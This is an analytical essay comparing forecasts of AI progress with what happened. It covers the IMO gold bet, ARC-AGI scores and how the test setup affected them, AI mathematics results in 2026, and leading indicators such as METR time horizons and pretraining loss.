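The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison in 2022. It asked 169 people for forecasts about risks to humanity, including some about AI benchmarks. Some were experts in the subjects and others were superforecasters, people with strong records in general forecasting. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to what then happened:

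| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, when Minerva had just reached 50.3% or was about to. Steinhardt thinks they may have run short of time.

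Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had come due, including those on climate and weapons. Individually, they did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Combining their forecasts made them much more accurate, but still not clearly better than extending the trend. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. That advantage would have been smaller on a new benchmark with only one or two scores.

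The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which secondary-school students attempt six hard problems over two days. In late 2021 Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano published both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold.

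We can score these forecasts by how surprising the result was, measured in bits, where a lower score is better. A forecaster who had given the actual result a 50% probability would score 1, and each halving of that probability adds one bit, so a forecaster who had said 25% would score 2.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |
| Experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 |
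| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2.3% | 5.4 |

Yudkowsky did best, but his lead of one bit was small, and he too had thought the result unlikely. Someone who commented on the bet beforehand had guessed 30%, based only on intuition. When Christiano made the bet, he said that it tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it would reveal little about trend extrapolation because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He added that it was not a good test of his view that crowded fields progress smoothly, since people had invested little in theorem-proving programs.

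He had also noted that his 8% forecast could be wrong because the bet covered four Olympiads, one of which might well contain problems that were easy for a machine. That is close to what happened. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, the coach of the US team, who rates problems in steps of five up to 50. The five problems the models solved were rated 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below.

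Someone who followed difficulty ratings instead of medals would have been less surprised. Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, including one rated 40. In May 2025, Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest. Epoch AI therefore saw the gold as progress in reliability rather than a sign of a new ability, because the models had one attempt and made no logical errors.

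Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those four years, and none did. A year later, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) that systems from two Chinese companies had earned perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad.

### ARC-AGI and the effect of the test setup

ARC-AGI is a series of tests by the AI researcher François Chollet, built from puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. In July 2024 someone asked on Metaculus when an AI would reach 85% on the first version. The median forecast for that question, *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024), was July 2026, with a quarter of the probability before late June 2025. An AI reached 85% in December 2024. Only four people had made forecasts, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

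The second version, ARC-AGI-2, was much harder. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025 (Chollet et al., 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). At one point that year, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a score of 50% or more by December at 6%, but the best score at the end of the year was 54%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026 (Manifold, *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%.

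The early part of this climb would have been hard to forecast six months ahead, and the end would have been easy. In May 2025 there was one very low score and no trend. By May 2026 the score was already 84.6% or higher, so it could rise by at most about 15 more points. A Metaculus forecast for the best score before 2027 gave a range of 94.4% to 98.3%, which contained the November result.

The yearly ARC Prize contest holds inputs roughly constant, because entrants' programs must run offline within fixed limits. For the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, the final crowd forecast in Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* gave a 54% chance of a score between 20% and 30%, and the winner scored 24.03%. But that forecast closed only as the contest was ending. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%, so anyone who expected another modest gain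 that year would have been wrong.

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced static puzzles with small games whose rules and goal a program must work out by playing. At launch, ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the tests, reported scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the best AI. The table shows scores for OpenAI's later models. The last column gives the standard score as odds of success against failure.

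| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | Adapted setup | Odds, standard setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | by July 2026 | 0.4% | | 1 to 249 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | 7.8% | | 1 to 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% | 1.7 to 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 70.3% | 100% | 2.4 to 1 |

The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores are also from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

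GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied the odds of success by 21, and GPT-6 Astra multiplied them by almost as much, 20. GPT-6 Astra looks like a break in percentage points because it gained 55 points, compared with 7 for the previous step. Someone who had assumed at the end of July that the next major model would again multiply the odds by 21 would have forecast 64%, close to the actual 62.7%.

That forecast would have needed some luck, because it rests on a single earlier step and nothing in the scores showed when the next model would come. Another factor of 20 after GPT-6 Astra would have given 97% on the standard setup, but GPT-6.2 Astra reached only 70.3%. The calculation also gives five weeks' notice, not six months'. In May 2026, the launch scores were a reason to expect progress to start at some point, but they didn't show how fast it would be.

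The adapted setup shows that the low early scores partly reflected how the test was run, not only the model's ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, says the company's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly, since it had solved long-standing mathematical problems. They found two causes, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) explains. The official test program deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest parts of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the old record instead, the score in its own comparison rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

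Earlier, a comment on a Manifold market had pointed to a blog post reporting that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had scored about 80% with a fairly simple test program. Nobody had verified the score, and it came from the public games, which people can study and adapt a program to. Still, a reader who took the report seriously would have suspected that models could do far better than their official scores.

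*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score to the test program, which only partly explains it. The test program accounts for the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% with similar help, so the model had improved too. Scores also depend on the amount of reasoning. On the standard setup, ARC Prize measured 38.6% for GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and 62.7% at the maximum. A forecast of the ARC-AGI-3 score therefore needs to specify the setup and the effort, just as a Go forecast needed to specify the hardware.

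### Mathematics in autumn 2026

The next results were on open research problems rather than tests. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported that AI agents had proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Who deserves credit for the method is disputed. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). OpenAI's results that day included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson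 describes the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November.

Nobody could have predicted a date for these proofs from a curve, because AI had previously solved almost no famous open problems, if any.

One branch of mathematics does have a numerical record, the highest known rank of an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is a kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how rich its set of fractional solutions is. The record was 24 in 2000, 28 in 2006 and 29 in 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it to 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). Three more ranks would have taken 54 years at the rate since 2006, or about 14 years at the rate since 2000, so the jump was large by either measure, coming about 52 or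 12 years early. The searches used a technique from 2006, so this was again a case of applying much more effort to an old method.

Forecasts from early 2026 were too cautious. In mid-January, the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted that AIs would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI had proved dozens of lesser-known theorems, and the blog's author had decided the forecast was clearly wrong, but then found the case more ambiguous than expected (*Hurtling through 2026*). In 2025, the same author had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks.

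The clearest public warning came in late July, when OpenAI mentioned in its post about ARC-AGI-3 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. Readers of the post had six weeks' notice that AI could settle well-known open problems, though solving a Millennium Prize problem would still be a much bigger step.

The inputs also changed. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, the equivalent of one agent working continuously for a century. A benchmark that tests one model on one question for a few hours can't show what thousands of agents can do together. For the October manuscripts, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), and got results on roughly 9%. An earlier model with a 0.1% success rate would have produced four results from the same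 list and attracted much less attention. Testing earlier models on those problems would have produced a useful curve of success rates.

### Whether underlying measures gave earlier warning

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months, and that the growth might recently have sped up. The measure avoids two problems of ordinary benchmarks because it has no ceiling of 100% and can combine easy and hard tasks in a single curve.

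The speed-up turned out to be real. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update that put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. Planned Obsolescence forecast in January that the longest horizon METR reported would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by early March considered this clearly too low. The time horizons were public in time for the autumn and correctly indicated the direction of change.

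But they would not have led anyone to expect a solution to Navier–Stokes. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result in July 2025, it roughly estimated how long top people need for the kinds of problems AI had mastered in turn: 0.1 minutes for school problems, one minute for MATH, ten for a US qualifying exam and 100 for the Olympiad (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*). If that time had kept growing tenfold each year, AI would have been solving problems that take a top mathematician about 24 hours in September 2026. Some of the 372 problems may have needed no more than that from the right expert, but experts had failed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem for generations.

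Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. A model that reaches the ceiling on one benchmark can still gain on harder ones. On this index, o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, Gemini 3 Pro 153.1 in November and GPT-5.4 Pro 158.6 in March 2026. Scores therefore rose by about 10 points a year over the first interval and 19 over the second. Each score is uncertain by about two points in either direction, so the second rate could easily be too high or too low by half.

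Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, published on 16 April 2026, was a more careful analysis. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures and tested how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The analysis came almost five months before the Navier–Stokes result and is the best example here of a public curve that gave a forecaster good reason to expect faster progress.

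Combined indices also disagree with one another. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares Epoch's index with one from Anthropic and says he could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's includes more programming and independent work, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. A single index can also hide differences between subjects. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that Anthropic's models had long done worse at mathematics than their overall index suggested, although that gap may have been narrowing by spring 2026. Forecasts of mathematical ability based on the overall index would have been too high for some companies and too low for others.

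Pretraining loss comes closest to the gradual measure that Rylan Schaeffer and his co-authors had in mind. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, averaged over every piece, so it has no all-or-nothing step. If the loss is L per piece, the model gives a passage of n pieces a probability of e^(−nL). For a hypothetical passage of 100 pieces, reducing the loss from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the probability from 0.7% to 37%, so a small change in loss can accompany a large change in results.

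*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with equal loss did about equally well on various tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when scoring gave partial credit. Loss can therefore show that a model is improving while its benchmark scores are flat, but a forecaster needs to know the threshold to predict when the scores will rise.

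On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Using this record, METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI's models therefore appear to have changed sharply months before the autumn proofs, but outsiders saw the figures only after the proofs.

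| Measure | Public when | Sign of faster progress | Before the September 2026 results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | by spring 2026 | doubling in about 3.5 months, not 7 | yes |
| Epoch AI's four measures | 16 April 2026 | strong evidence in three | yes |
| OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 test | 29 July 2026 | 38.3% with two settings changed | yes, by about five weeks |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 22 November 2026 | falling about seven times faster | no |

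### Why benchmark curves are hard to extend

Benchmark designers often choose questions that current models get wrong, which makes later progress look more sudden. Suppose the best model solves 500 of 1,000 puzzles, and a designer builds a new benchmark from the other 500. The next model solves the same 500 puzzles and 250 of the others. The top score then rises from 50% to 75% on the full set, but from 0% to 50% on the new benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 and MATH both began with very low scores, so this way of choosing questions may explain part of their steep rise.

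Models then approach the maximum score on such benchmarks within a year or two, often before there are enough results to fit a curve. Above 95%, further progress barely changes the score, and flawed questions can affect it as much as ability does. Designers can't easily replace the old tests. In May 2026, Epoch AI suggested that a new benchmark would have to give up at least one of four convenient features: using only text, taking little time, being easy to grade, and having human experts who still outperform AI. Longer or harder-to-grade tests cost more to run, so their curves will probably have fewer points.

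Outsiders also see only the models that companies choose to test in public. The 2025 Olympiad gold came from experimental models, and OpenAI used an unreleased one for its October manuscripts. According to a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, one person who took part in both the Hypermind contest and the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament declined to answer the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for many months before the public did.
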